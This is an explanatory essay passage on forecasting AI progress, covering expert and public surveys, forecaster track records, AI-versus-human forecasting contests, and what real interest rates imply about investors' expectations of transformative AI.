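The panel answered before the autumn's results came out. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR published a figure close to that forecast, 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By November the longest horizon at 50% success was around 40 hours, so the longest at 80% was probably well above 3.4 hours.

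*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, says that the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier that summer. The group forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

In August, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

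The staff see new models before the public does, and many of them do the kind of work AI is best at. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of other US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. So the staff may be right about their own jobs but too optimistic about everyone else's. They also chose to work at an AI company and may own shares in it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Even if one group had done better, that wouldn't settle whose long-term forecast to trust. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI, because one of them thinks that benchmarks reveal little about real work.

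Forecasts in general have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and betting contracts. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. But these forecasts were made only hours to years ahead, so they provide little evidence about anyone's skill at predicting 2050.

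Machines have also become good at forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

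Cowen's prediction therefore looks much better than Silver's, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual program. Forecasting takes judgment, but each question eventually gets a definite answer, as in mathematics.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates can therefore be used to forecast advanced AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that such beliefs should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

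A standard formula for the real interest rate r is

r = d + g × s

Here d is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and s is how fast extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If s is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose s is 1, d is 1% and people will consume 30% more next year. A dollar next year is then worth 77% as much to them as a dollar now (1/1.3), and impatience reduces this to 76%. They will lend a dollar only if they get back at least $1.31, so the interest rate has to be about 31%. If consumption grows by 2% instead, the rate has to be only about 3%.

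Anthropic put the answers to its survey into an economic model, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. If investors shared these expectations, the formula would give real interest rates of about 6% and 18% for that year.

A risk of extinction adds roughly its yearly probability to the interest rate, because lenders may not be alive to collect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. That is less than 0.1% a year, which would be undetectable in bond prices. A 25% chance of extinction over 25 years would add about 1.2 percentage points to the rate.

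Actual long-term rates have been far below 18%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% above inflation in early 2023 and about 2.5% in 2025. In the first version of their argument, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

But low interest rates are weaker evidence against an AI boom than they seem. Suppose the economy will grow 2% a year for 30 years unless an AI boom raises growth to 30% after the first ten. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today without the boom but only about 34 cents with it, because the boom would make people so rich that $100 would hardly matter to them. Investors who aren't sure which will happen should pay an average of the two values, weighted by probability.

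| Chance of a boom | Price today | Yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41.20 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37.11 | 3.4% |
| 50% | $20.77 | 5.4% |
| 100% | $0.34 | 20.9% |

Even if investors saw a 50% chance of an enormous boom, the 30-year rate would rise by less than 2.5 percentage points. The rate rose by about one point between 2023 and 2025, which would fit a perceived chance of roughly one in four, but heavier government borrowing or tighter central bank policy could also explain the whole rise. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not consider such a boom nearly certain, but weak evidence that they considered it unlikely.

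Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." When growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. But growth can also bring new and better goods. If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, they would have a strong reason to save for it, and interest rates could even fall.

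It is also unclear whether people who expect a catastrophe would borrow and spend. Many would carry on as before, since they would still need their savings if they were wrong. Investors who think the market is mistaken can't easily correct it. They could bet on rising interest rates, but they might have to wait years for other investors to agree, and if AI killed everyone they would have no time to spend the profit.

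Interest rates depend on economic growth, and only indirectly on what machines can do. Human-level AI might cost too much to use widely at first, or slow construction of factories and power stations might limit growth. So an investor could expect human-level AI within ten years and still buy a 30-year bond at 2.5%.

### What forecasts add to direct evidence

An expert's forecast is mostly an interpretation of public results. If experts move their forecasts earlier because of the Riemann proof, treating both the proof and the new forecasts as evidence counts the proof twice. A forecast adds more evidence when the forecaster has private knowledge, as AI companies' staff do about unreleased models. Market prices could in principle combine such knowledge from many investors, but a 30-year interest rate depends on too many other things for anyone to infer that knowledge from it.

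Old forecasts are also useful as a record of how unlikely a result seemed beforehand, because people tend to remember their earlier doubts as smaller than they were. Superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, so it is hard to argue that this success was always to be expected.

That number also depended on what forecasters knew about methods in 2022. Someone who has since learned how much models improve by training on problems with checkable answers may reasonably conclude that the medal was more likely than it seemed, whether human-level AI was near or far.
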